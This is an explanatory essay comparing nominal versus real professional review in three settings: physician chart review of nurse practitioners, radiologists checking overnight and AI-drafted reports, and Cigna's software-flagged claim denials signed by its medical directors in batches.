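Nurse practitioners are advanced practice registered nurses (APRNs) with graduate training who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. In July 2026, 27 states and Washington, D.C., let them practise without a formal tie to a doctor (Cortigiano, 2026, *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state*). Since September, nurse practitioners in Wisconsin have been able to apply to practise without a collaborating physician, although Medicare's billing rules may still require one (Reynolds, 2026, *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians*).

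Most other states require a written agreement with a collaborating physician. The agreement usually covers what the nurse may prescribe, how to reach the doctor and how the doctor will check the nurse's work. The nurse then sees patients and signs prescriptions alone. The doctor approves the arrangement in advance and reviews some of the charts afterwards, so a mistake can reach the patient before the doctor has a chance to see it.

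*Chart Review Requirements by State (NP Guide)* (Turitzin, 2026) compares 25 states. Only Georgia, Indiana, Missouri and Tennessee specify both the share of charts a doctor must review and a deadline. New York and Ohio specify only how often the doctor must review charts, 16 states leave the details largely to the agreement between the doctor and the nurse practitioner, and three set no general requirement. Turitzin runs a company that matches nurse practitioners with doctors, but cites the law for each state.

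The table compares three of the stricter states. Its sources are Missouri's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it; the Tennessee Board of Medical Examiners' 2016 guide, *Physician Supervision of PAs and APNs*; and Chapter 360-32 of the Georgia Composite Medical Board's rules, *Nurse Protocol Agreements Pursuant to O.C.G.A. Section 43-34-25*.

| | Missouri | Tennessee | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
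| Routine charts | 10% every 14 days | 20%, which Turitzin says is due every 30 days | 10% a year |
| Charts with controlled substances | 20% every 14 days | All, within 10 days of the examination | All, at least quarterly |
| Doctor's presence | Usually every two weeks | Every 30 days at a remote site | One observed session a year |
| Distance | Agreement can waive the limit for telehealth | No mileage limit in the guide | Doctor's main practice in Georgia or within 50 miles |
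| Limit per doctor | Six full-time equivalents | None | Eight full-time equivalents |

Missouri and Georgia exempt some settings, such as inpatient hospital care in Missouri, from their limits on the number of nurses. Missouri has also relaxed its distance rule. Before 2018, a nurse practitioner had to work within 30 miles of the doctor, or within 50 miles in an area short of health professionals. The state then raised the limit to 75 miles by road, according to AmSpa's *Missouri Relaxes Geographic Limitations on APRN's Collaborative Agreements* (2018).

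Georgia is the most demanding of the three for controlled substances, even though it allows the longest wait for chart review. At least once a quarter, a doctor there must examine or evaluate every patient who gets a controlled substance from a nurse practitioner. Tennessee requires a doctor's approval before a patient's first prescription for many of these drugs, according to Zivian Health, a company that helps arrange collaborations. Georgia's rule gives the doctor information that a chart cannot provide, and Tennessee's lets the doctor stop a prescription before the patient takes the drug.

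The percentages also don't determine who chooses the charts. Missouri's statute requires the nurse to submit at least 10% of them but does not say how to select them, so a nurse could submit only the tidiest. Indiana requires a random sample of at least 5%. The doctor may learn more about the nurse's ordinary work from a small random sample than from a larger one the nurse picked.

### How often doctors look at the charts

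The largest survey here, Martin and Alexander's *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*, questioned 8,701 advanced practice nurses in 29 states in late 2017. About 57% of those who answered the question said their supervising physician reviewed medical records. Half communicated with that physician in person at least once a month. Asking a doctor for advice was evidently much more common than chart review, since 94% had discussed at least one patient with a member of their physician team in the previous month.

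The other 43% were not necessarily breaking the law, since some states did not require chart review. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which designed the survey, recommends letting nurse practitioners work independently. Doctors might also have described their own involvement more generously.

*NPs Have Little Interaction With Supervising Physicians*, an article in the urgent care journal JUCM, reports even less contact in a more recent survey of 1,486 nurse practitioners in North Carolina. In the survey, 45.2% said their supervising physician had never reviewed their care plans or notes, and 34.8% had never been at the same practice site as that physician in the previous six months. Nurse practitioners who resent the supervision requirement may have been more likely to respond, but even if the true share with no review were half as high, more than a fifth would have a supervising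 physician who had never reviewed their care plans or notes.

Those doctors may well have complied with the state's rules. North Carolina requires a continuing quality review, with meetings at least every six months once an agreement is established, but it doesn't specify how many charts the doctor must review. The North Carolina Administrative Code's *Quality Assurance Standards for a Collaborative Practice Agreement* allows the doctor to be available by telephone or other remote means.

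Florida leaves even more to the physician and the nurse practitioner. Its nursing board no longer receives or reviews their protocols, according to Turitzin's *How many charts must a collaborating physician review for a Florida NP?* (2026). *Exploring Collaborative Practice Agreements Between Nurse Practitioners And Physicians* surveyed the state's nurse practitioners, and 24% said their agreement contained no terms of physician collaboration.

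### What a monthly fee buys

Most nurse practitioners work for a hospital, health system or medical practice that already employs doctors. A nurse practitioner who opens a clinic has to find a doctor to collaborate with, and often has to pay. In Martin and Alexander's survey, a fifth of respondents said that they or their employer paid a fee for the collaboration agreement. In private practices run by advanced practice nurses, 54% did. Nurses who paid out of their own pockets spent a median of $500 a month to maintain the agreement, and as much as $4,167.

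Online marketplaces now find doctors for these nurses and may help with the contract, record sharing and scheduling. The doctor signs the agreement, answers questions and reviews whatever charts the state or the contract requires. Space Coast Daily's *Collaborating Physicians in Florida* (2025), a promotional article for one such platform, says fees elsewhere often start at $800 a month. DirectShifts' *NP Collaborative Practice Agreements*, from a staffing company, quotes $1,000 to $1,800 in states with standard restrictions and $1,200 to $2,500 in Missouri, Alabama and Mississippi. These are sellers' figures, and they suggest prices have risen since 2017 or the marketplaces serve a more expensive part of the market.

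Suppose a nurse practitioner sees 20 patients a day for 20 days a month, producing 400 charts, and pays the doctor $500, the 2017 median. If the doctor values their time at $150 an hour, the fee covers 200 minutes. The patient volume and hourly rate are assumptions, and the table covers only chart review, not the doctor's other duties.

| Share reviewed | Charts a month | Fee per chart | Minutes per chart |
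|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in Indiana | 20 | $25.00 | 10 |
| 10%, as in Missouri | 40 | $12.50 | 5 |
| 20%, as in Tennessee | 80 | $6.25 | 2.5 |

Five minutes may be enough to read a routine note and see whether the treatment fits the diagnosis. At $1,200 a month, the bottom of DirectShifts' range for Missouri, the doctor could spend 12 minutes on each chart. So the fees may be high enough to pay for a real review of a small sample. But a doctor who drives an hour each way to the clinic twice a month spends 240 minutes driving, which is more time than the $500 covers.

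The doctor gets less money and time per chart when a nurse practitioner prescribes many controlled substances. If half of the 400 patients in Tennessee were prescribed one, the doctor would have to review 200 charts, at $2.50 and one minute each.

Doctors can also hold several agreements at once. In Missouri, six full-time nurse practitioners with the same caseload would produce 240 charts for review each month, or 20 hours of work at five minutes per chart. A Tennessee doctor with 20 nurse practitioners would have 1,600 charts a month, which would take 133 hours to review, and would collect $10,000 a month at the median fee. Tennessee doesn't limit the number of nurse practitioners per doctor, but it expects doctors to take on only as many as they can properly supervise. Missouri's medical board must collect and publish the names of everyone each doctor collaborates with, so an outsider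 could at least find out which doctors have the most agreements.

DirectShifts recommends paying the collaborating doctor a flat fee that doesn't depend on how many patients the nurse sees or how many hours the doctor works. A doctor on a flat fee has no financial reason to approve any particular chart, unlike Ricky Joe Nelson, whom an internet pharmacy paid for each prescription he approved. But the doctor also earns the same for reading 40 charts as for reading none. Turitzin's company advertises help to "find a collaborating physician who actually reviews", which suggests that some don't. Sometimes charts go unreviewed because of the nurse. Turitzin writes that some doctors are willing to review charts but never receive them in a usable form.

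### Georgia's dispute over paying the supervisor

A nurse practitioner who pays a collaborating physician is paying their own supervisor. A 2006 Georgia law addresses this by generally forbidding doctors to be employees of the nurses they supervise. Many nurse-owned clinics paid their doctors through other companies instead.

In May 2026 Georgia's medical board interpreted the law more strictly, saying that a doctor who receives any compensation for overseeing a nurse-owned clinic counts as the clinic's employee, according to WABE's *Nurses warn that new interpretation of Georgia law will mean less care*. AJC's *Nurses concerned about Georgia medical board's announcement on IV clinics* (2026) reports that the board was responding to a rise in agreements that broke the law, including some in which nurses unlawfully paid their doctors.

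Some doctors ended their agreements or considered doing so. Robin Pingeton, a nurse practitioner who owns a clinic, told WSB-TV that "nobody's going to consult for free" (*Nurse practitioners say new guidance from state may end up closing down*, 2026). Nurses warned legislators that rural clinics might close. The Medical Association of Georgia replied that the board had only explained an existing law, and that withdrawing the statement would show that protests could stop the board from enforcing the law.

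The board had described its statement as preliminary guidance and promised to discuss it further. By August, Holloway, a Georgia healthcare lawyer, was advising clients that the board meant to judge these relationships by how they worked in practice, regardless of the paperwork.

A supervisor who depends on a nurse practitioner's money has a reason to be lenient, but a state that requires supervision and forbids nurse practitioners to pay for it may leave them unable to work. The New York State Education Department says that a nurse practitioner may generally pay fair market value for chart review and consultation, but not a percentage of the practice's income. This removes the doctor's direct stake in that income, but the nurse practitioner still chooses the doctor and could replace a strict one.

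### What happened when states dropped the requirement

Several economists have compared states that relaxed their rules with states that kept them, before and after the change. Morris Kleiner and colleagues, in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), found that stricter prescribing rules for nurse practitioners raised the price of a routine child health examination by 3% to 16%. They found no evidence that the rules affected infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Those are crude measures of quality, since few of a nurse practitioner's mistakes lead to an infant's death or a lawsuit.

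Jeffrey Traczynski and Victoria Udalova (2018) found that letting nurse practitioners work without physician supervision led to more routine check-ups and fewer emergency visits for conditions that good primary care can manage. Diane Alexander and Molly Schnell, in *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered* (2019), found that independent prescribing was associated with better self-reported mental health and fewer deaths related to mental illness, including suicides. These gains were concentrated in places with few psychiatrists. More patients probably got treatment, and the benefit to them could outweigh some loss of quality, so these results do not prove that supervision was useless for patients who already had care.

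*The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing* (Janet Currie, Anran Li and Molly Schnell, 2023) reports a less favourable result. When states let nurse practitioners prescribe controlled substances independently, general practitioners began prescribing more opioids and anti-anxiety drugs, and more often prescribed the two together, contrary to guidelines. The researchers think doctors who faced new competition became more willing to give patients what they wanted. Ending supervision can therefore cause harm even if the nurse practitioners prescribe carefully.

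Doctors' groups rely more on direct comparisons between the two professions. The American Medical Association's *Summary of studies on scope of practice* (2025) cites a study by the economists David Chan and Yiqun Chen of 44 Veterans Affairs emergency departments, where nurse practitioners worked without supervision. Chan and Chen compared patients who arrived when more or fewer nurse practitioners were on duty, so their results are less likely to reflect sicker patients going to doctors. Treatment by a nurse practitioner lengthened stays by 11% and raised preventable hospitalisations within 30 days by 20%. But in randomly chosen pairs of one nurse practitioner and one doctor, the nurse practitioner did better 38% of the time.

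This is good evidence that doctors were better on average at emergency care. It measures independent practice, not supervision, because it has no group of nurse practitioners whose charts a doctor reviewed. A doctor reading 10% of the charts two weeks later could not have shortened any of those stays, although the feedback might have improved the nurse practitioner's later decisions.

The studies of state laws come closer to testing supervision, but they treat each state's requirement as a single rule, so they cannot distinguish a doctor who works on site from one who signed through a website. None of them compares nurses whose doctors review 5% of charts with nurses whose doctors review 20%. Martin and Alexander found that the odds of a nurse reporting significant restrictions on care were 40% higher in states that mandated record review, but this survey correlation does not show whether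 the restrictions hurt patients or prevented mistakes.

### When a board can discipline the doctor

In Missouri, the medical board may not discipline a doctor over care delegated to a nurse if the doctor followed the collaboration rules. A doctor who follows those rules and reviews the required 10% of charts can't be disciplined over that care, even if the other 90% contain a pattern of serious errors. The rule gives doctors the kind of clear standard that debt-collection lawyers wanted, but little reason to do more than the minimum.

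Tennessee is stricter. Its board says that a supervising physician's duty covers the nurse's whole practice, including charts the physician did not review, and that the physician may face discipline for inadequate supervision. Georgia's rules similarly make the physician responsible for all medical acts the nurse performs under the agreement.

Boards often act only after a patient has been harmed. In July 2023 Jenifer Cleveland died after an intravenous infusion at a spa in Wortham, Texas. That October the Texas Medical Board temporarily suspended the licence of the spa's medical director, a doctor, over his supervision of the business. Texas later passed a law, named after Cleveland, on who may order and give such infusions. The spa operated under the authority of a doctor who was not there, an arrangement similar to chart review of a nurse practitioner, though the case did not involve such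 review.

Discipline deters absent doctors only if the board has the staff to find them. Georgia makes doctors responsible for everything their nurses do. Yet *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* (Teegardin, 2026) reports a study by the consumer group Public Citizen that ranks the state's board next to last in the country for serious disciplinary action against doctors. Missouri's statute allows its board to inspect agreements at random but does not require it to. Such inspections could reveal a missing review before anyone is hurt.

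### Access to advice or a fee for a name

Physicians argue that nurse practitioners have less training than doctors and should have one to turn to when a patient's condition is complicated. The American Medical Association cites a survey of more than 500 nurse practitioners who named help with complex cases, mentorship and patient safety as benefits of working with physicians. A collaboration agreement also gives an injured patient or a medical board a second person to hold accountable. According to DirectShifts' *The Hidden Cost of Hiring an NP in a Supervision State*, doctors typically charge for this liability or become more selective about whom they work with. If they do turn down careless nurse practitioners, requiring an agreement could protect patients even when the doctor seldom reads a chart.

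The nurses reply that they are paying for a signature. In the North Carolina survey, 59.8% disagreed that a supervising physician helped them to practise effectively. The agreement also makes a nurse's patients depend on a doctor they may never meet. If a Georgia doctor dies or leaves and no substitute has signed the agreement, the nurse loses the authority to prescribe until the board receives a new agreement.

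The two sides are partly describing different nurses. Those who work beside a doctor can ask for advice at any time, and most would presumably do so without a legal requirement. The mandate matters most for nurses who work alone, who tend to get the least supervision and pay the most for it. In Martin and Alexander's survey, 13% of nurses whose doctor worked in the same office reported paying a fee, compared with 35% of those whose doctor worked outside their town.

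Reviewing a tenth of an experienced nurse's charts, when the patients are routine, seems unlikely to prevent enough mistakes to justify closing a clinic that cannot find a doctor. Supervision is easier to justify when the nurse is new or the drug is dangerous, and some states already require more of it in those cases. Missouri generally requires a month of practice with the doctor continuously present before a nurse works alone, and North Carolina requires monthly meetings for the first six months. Nurse practitioners at Done renewed stimulant prescriptions in seconds for patients they had never met. That business would have been much harder to run under Georgia's rule of a quarterly examination by a doctor than under a 10% chart review.

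## Who reads the scan when another radiologist or an AI drafts the report?

A doctor who reviews a nurse practitioner's chart sees only what the nurse practitioner wrote down. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, can check someone else's work better because they can open the same images. Hospitals have relied on this for more than 20 years, with one radiologist interpreting scans overnight and another signing the official report the next day. Some hospitals now have AI draft the report. But a radiologist can sign without opening the images, and one in Georgia did so tens of thousands of times.

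### Night reads from Sydney

By the early 2000s, US emergency rooms were ordering many more CT scans, and hospitals needed radiologists to read them at night. Radiologists were scarce, and those who worked at night typically took at least half of the next day off. *Globalization comes to radiology* (Brice, 2003) describes how practices began hiring "nighthawk" companies. Some of these companies' radiologists lived where it was daytime. The largest company, NightHawk Radiology Services of Idaho, had 16 US-trained radiologists in Sydney and expected to read more than 300,000 studies in 2003. If each radiologist worked 250 eight-hour shifts a year, that would be 75 studies per shift, or a little over six minutes each. In a later press release, NightHawk said it served 26% of US hospitals.

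Arjun Kalyanpur, a Yale-trained radiologist, read American scans from Bangalore. He told the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging that this work required American board certification, a licence in the state the scan came from and US malpractice insurance. Even so, nighthawks usually gave only a preliminary read, which the emergency doctor could act on immediately. A radiologist at the American practice then issued the final read, which is the signed, official report.

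Medicare was one reason for this arrangement, since federal law forbids it to pay for most services performed abroad. CMS's *Services Not Provided Within United States* (2007) confirmed that the ban covers any part of a service that an American provider subcontracts overseas, such as to a radiologist in India. Practices therefore paid the nighthawks themselves, at $50 to $80 a scan, and billed Medicare for their own final read the next day. Judging by Brice's figures, Medicare patients made up only about a fifth of the work. But Kalyanpur said it was simpler to treat every scan the same way than to sort them by insurer, so many patients without Medicare also had their scans read twice.

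The second reader examines the images again, compares them with any earlier scans, and corrects the report. The correction may come too late to prevent a mistake. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, mention a patient who went home from an emergency department because a preliminary read had missed a large pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The hospital called the patient back six hours later, after a senior radiologist had noticed the collapsed lung. CRICO's *Teleradiology Risks Elevated*, an article from a malpractice insurer, describes a study of malpractice claims that unexpectedly found that second reads themselves carried a high risk. This may be because a correction helps only if someone tells the treating doctor.

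### How often the second reader disagrees

*The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* (Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) compared preliminary and final reports for 7,209 after-hours CT scans at a German university hospital. The final reader changed 17% of the reports, and 6% in a way that mattered clinically, such as adding a missed fracture. By comparison, Ralph Gulko, who approved debt-collection lawsuits at Pressler and Pressler, rejected about 1.5% of them. Trainees wrote most of the German preliminary reports, which probably raised the number of changes, but the senior radiologists were evidently reading the scans.

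Working remotely made little difference. The rate of important changes was 5.8% for scans from eight smaller hospitals and 6.1% for the university's own, although the radiologists could not see earlier scans from the smaller hospitals. The final readers presumably could not see them either, so both may have missed the same things. The researchers did not know what later happened to the patients, so they could measure disagreement but not who was right.

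Other studies have found lower rates. *Discrepancy rates of preliminary and final reports for after-hours pediatric teleradiology interpretations* (Pfeifer and Dinh, 2021) reviewed 8,778 children's scans and found disagreements that would change treatment in 1.6%. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Teleradiology interpretations may differ from final reads*, a California study of 550 cases found major disagreements in about 6% of CT scans, but attributed only eight to a misreading by the remote radiologist.

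The largest dataset comes from Virtual Radiologic, a US teleradiology company. Applied Radiology's *Discrepancies Found Among 5.9 Million Radiological Examinations* reports 8,444 major and 17,208 minor discrepancies among 5,883,980 preliminary reads from 2012 to 2016. That is about one major discrepancy per 700 scans, compared with one per 17 in the German study. Better radiologists and easier scans might explain some of this difference, but so might the fact that hospitals reported discrepancies voluntarily. If a final reader noticed an error and didn't report it, or signed without looking, the company's data would show agreement.

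It is also hard to say what rate would be acceptable. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* cites published rates of 2.0% to 15.1% for trainees' CT reports and notes that the UK has no official standard.

### Rajashakher Reddy's 70,000 reports

Rajashakher Reddy's Atlanta company, Reddy Solutions, interpreted scans for hospitals in the Southeast that had no full-time radiologists. According to the US Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011), he had technicians called radiology practice assistants look at the images and write the reports. They were not qualified to interpret scans and were paid a fraction of a radiologist's salary. Reddy then signed the reports or told his staff to sign for him, usually without looking at the images himself.

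He signed over 70,000 reports in eight months, or about 290 a day including weekends. That would have allowed around 100 seconds each in an eight-hour day. This is fast, but most of the work was X-rays, and radiologists in some studies have read chest X-rays in under 20 seconds, so the number of reports could not prove that he had skipped the images.

The computer logs showed that Reddy had viewed images fewer than 5,900 times in those months. Even if each viewing was for a different report, he signed more than 64,000 reports without opening the scan. Dozens of reports also carried his electronic signature from times when he was on planes without internet access. When the government subpoenaed the logs, Reddy told employees to destroy them and create new ones that showed him viewing the images.

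A jury convicted a teleradiologist of 29 counts of fraud and one of obstruction of justice, according to HealthExec's *Teleradiologist found guilty of fraud*. He was sentenced to four and a half years in prison and had to pay $919,000 in restitution, about $13 for each report he signed. In a later Maryland case, non-doctors at Alpha Diagnostics interpreted X-rays, and the reports went out with a doctor's copied or forged signature. Two patients died because no qualified radiologist had read their X-rays, according to trial testimony described by the US Department of Justice. The man who directed the scheme was sentenced to ten years in prison.

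Reddy did not become a criminal by using drafts from someone without an American licence. In 2002 the Indian company Wipro began offering drafts by radiologists in Bangalore who could not practise in the United States. A junior radiologist wrote the draft and a specialist checked it. The American radiologist then viewed the images, edited the report and signed it, and could phone the specialist with questions. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who chaired his hospital's department, told Brice that he saw no legal problem if the Indian doctors only gave an opinion and left the decision to the American, though he thought a jury might find the arrangement odd. Wipro said it made American radiologists 30% to 40% more productive, which would mean roughly a quarter less time on each study. 5C Network's *Overnight preliminary reads for US radiology, from India’s largest reporting network* advertises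 a similar service with AI-assisted workflow, in which a US radiologist still signs the final report.

### Why radiologists can check a draft

Gulko and many of the doctors who signed brace orders lacked the evidence they needed, so more time would not have helped them. But a radiologist with the scan open has the evidence the report is based on, and can notice a fracture that the drafter missed.

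Radiologists can also disagree more easily than doctors who approve prescriptions for online clinics. A clinic may lose a sale when a doctor refuses a prescription, but a radiologist who disagrees with a draft can change a sentence and sign, and the practice still gets paid. The software can save both versions of the report and record who viewed the images, so a hospital can measure how often its radiologists make changes and check whether they opened the scan.

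These advantages depend on the radiologist having enough time. Nighthawk companies were already hoping to sell final reads in 2003, partly because this would spare the local practice from rereading the previous night's scans, but it would also have removed the second reader.

### What happens when AI writes the draft

The best evidence from everyday practice comes from Huang and colleagues at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois. Their AI model drafted a report within seconds of an X-ray, and radiologists who chose to use the draft edited and signed it. The researchers compared 11,980 of these reports with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written earlier without AI. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. In a blind review of 800 reports, other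 radiologists found no difference in accuracy.

The radiologists also changed a lot of the text. They made a median of 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays. Some of these changes were surely matters of style. But the researchers also checked the drafts for unexpected collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) that needed urgent attention, and the system had identified 24 of 33. The other nine drafts reported no significant pneumothorax, so a radiologist who signed them unread would have missed those cases, though radiologists had described all but one as small, suspected or uncertain.

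A study by Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues gives more reason to worry about the radiologist who signs. Five radiologists used AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays, and the share they approved without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2% during the experiment, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times*. If the drafts did not improve, the radiologists either stopped making unnecessary edits or checked less carefully. Checking less carefully would be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when the evidence points the other way. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* quotes the researchers' call for more work on how growing confidence in AI affects radiologists' decisions.

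*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) tested this more directly by planting one to three errors in half the drafts. The three radiologists worked faster and did not make significantly more clinically important errors, but a study that small could easily have missed a moderate increase. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* also tested three radiologists. One became 27% faster, one may have become slightly faster, and the third showed no gain. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) found the largest time saving, but its results are preliminary and rely on times the readers reported themselves.

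| Study | Without AI, or at the start | With AI, or at the end | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, X-rays in live practice | 189 seconds | 160 seconds | 15.5% |
| Hong and colleagues, chest X-rays | 25.8 seconds | 19.3 seconds | 25% |
| *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, simulated drafts | 573 seconds | 435 seconds | 24% |
| *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, writing time | 114 seconds | 105 seconds | 8%, not significant |
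| *NV-Reason-CT*, CT scans | 26 minutes | 13 minutes | 50% |

Carey, in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, reports that reporting time fell by nearly a quarter across 52,230 CT studies at Northwestern. Most of these time savings are no larger than what Wipro claimed for its human drafts. Savings of this size are plausible if radiologists still examine the images but no longer dictate the whole report. A much larger saving would make it more important to check whether they were still examining the images.

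Drafts can also improve the final report. In *From Bench to Bedside*, a 2025 study in which junior radiologists edited AI drafts before a senior radiologist finalised them, at least three expert judges preferred the AI-assisted report to one written unaided in 52.7% of comparisons. The figure for unedited AI reports was only 30%, so the junior radiologists' editing seems to have helped. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, cites another study in which AI drafts helped radiologists detect 90.8% of one type of chest abnormality, up from 84.3%, though one of its researchers worked for the developer.

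### Scans that no radiologist reads

Europe already allows AI to report some scans alone. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, which permits sale in the EU, for software that issues final reports on chest X-rays when it is highly certain they are normal (MedImaging International (2022)). In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received a CE mark for breast screening software. Constantin (2026) explains in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the software can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, while at least one radiologist still reads every other mammogram. The certificate covers organised screening programmes but not patients with symptoms. Vara says about 97% of screening images are normal, so the software could save radiologists a lot of work, but Constantin notes that the company's main study tested a different way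 of using it.

In the United States, even software that only drafts reports for a radiologist to sign was still awaiting FDA authorisation in June 2026. Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) reports that radiology practices were already using such tools in research studies approved by ethics boards. The FDA has given several of them "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its review but is not approval. Cognita's chest X-ray model had received it by March, according to Hall's *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Aidoc's software had followed by June, and a notice in Imaging Technology News (2026) said it was for investigational use only. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another designation in November.

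The safety of removing the radiologist depends heavily on the model. Hong compared four models and found that the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67%, and the share containing hallucinations from 5% to 55%, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Some systems come close to human performance. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, another systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports.

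### What jurors make of a radiologist who disagrees with AI

American malpractice law generally holds the doctor responsible whether or not AI was involved, and software companies face little liability, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Few such cases have public outcomes, so Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave mock jurors hypothetical ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in their first experiment, with more than 1,300 participants, jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced this effect, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

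The second experiment varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a case in which AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The researchers randomly assigned 282 people to one of two versions of the case. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

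These were short written cases, without the expert witnesses or deliberation of a real trial. Still, they suggest that a radiologist takes a personal risk by overruling AI. In earlier work, the team also found that jurors were more lenient when a radiologist had agreed with the AI. A radiologist worried about being sued therefore has a reason to agree with the software whether or not it flags a scan, even though the point of requiring a signature is to get an independent judgment.

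Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result would protect that judgment and apparently reduce the legal risk. But it is hard to combine with AI drafting, which saves time by giving the radiologist a report to start from. Northwestern's system saved an average of 29 seconds per X-ray, and a separate first look could easily use that up. Agreeing with every flag is quicker for the radiologist, but Baird points out that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up tests, and that everyone pays more for health care.

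## Does a doctor decide when an insurer's software proposes a denial?

When an insurer's software proposes to deny a claim, the company's doctor may see little more than the billing codes for the procedure and the diagnosis, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI draft can look at the scan. Many American states require a doctor or another qualified professional to make or review such denials. Lawsuits accuse Cigna and UnitedHealth of leaving the decision to software. Both companies deny it, and neither case has reached trial.

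### Why a denial needs a professional

Health insurers generally pay only for care that is "medically necessary", roughly meaning that accepted medical practice supports it for that patient. They may check this before treatment (prior authorisation) or when the bill arrives. Insurers can usually approve a claim without a doctor's review. But an insurer that calls care unnecessary contradicts the doctor who treated the patient, and saves money by doing so. California law therefore allows only a licensed physician, or a licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", to deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity.

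As at an online clinic, a doctor who refuses to sign costs the insurer money, because the insurer then has to pay the claim. The refusal rate here is the share of proposed denials that the doctor overturns.

### Cigna's batches of denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". According to internal documents and former employees, it worked as follows:

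1. Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it would accept certain tests and procedures.
2. Software compared incoming claims with the list and flagged any that did not match.
3. The flagged claims went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna.
4. The medical director signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A doctor who used to work there said that signing a batch of 50 took ten seconds. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

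Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said Cigna wanted it because conventional denials were expensive. Each one passed through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than a conventional review would have cost, so the denials were worth making only if doctors spent almost no time on them.

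Dopke's denials included a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, who is himself a doctor. A second Cigna doctor rejected van Terheyden's appeal because he had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would have required a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the denials were correct. ProPublica reported figures from a congressional committee chair on Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that replace traditional Medicare. Patients in those plans appealed about one in five denials of prior authorisation, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. The plans and requests were different from those in PxDx, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but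 the success rate is some reason to doubt unappealed denials too.

### Cigna's defence and the lawsuit

Cigna says it designed PxDx to pay routine, correctly coded claims faster. Cigna (2025) denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could then approve the denial. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It also stresses that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care, though some patients got unexpected bills.

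The strongest part of this defence is that some coverage rules are simple. If a plan covers a test for only five diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a doctor may have nothing left to judge. A list can also prevent inconsistent decisions. But the outside reviewer in van Terheyden's case decided it by reading his medical record, which doctors using PxDx reportedly did not do. And if checking the claim against the list settles the question, the doctor's signature only satisfies a law that requires one.

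Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that they had adequately alleged a violation of the state's licensed-physician rule. They alleged that software denied the claims and that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee it. Drozd had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had failed to review the claims.

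He also concluded that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, did not override California's rule, because the rule regulates insurance. Under the rule, Californians can no longer accept a lower premium in return for letting someone or something other than a licensed professional judge medical necessity.

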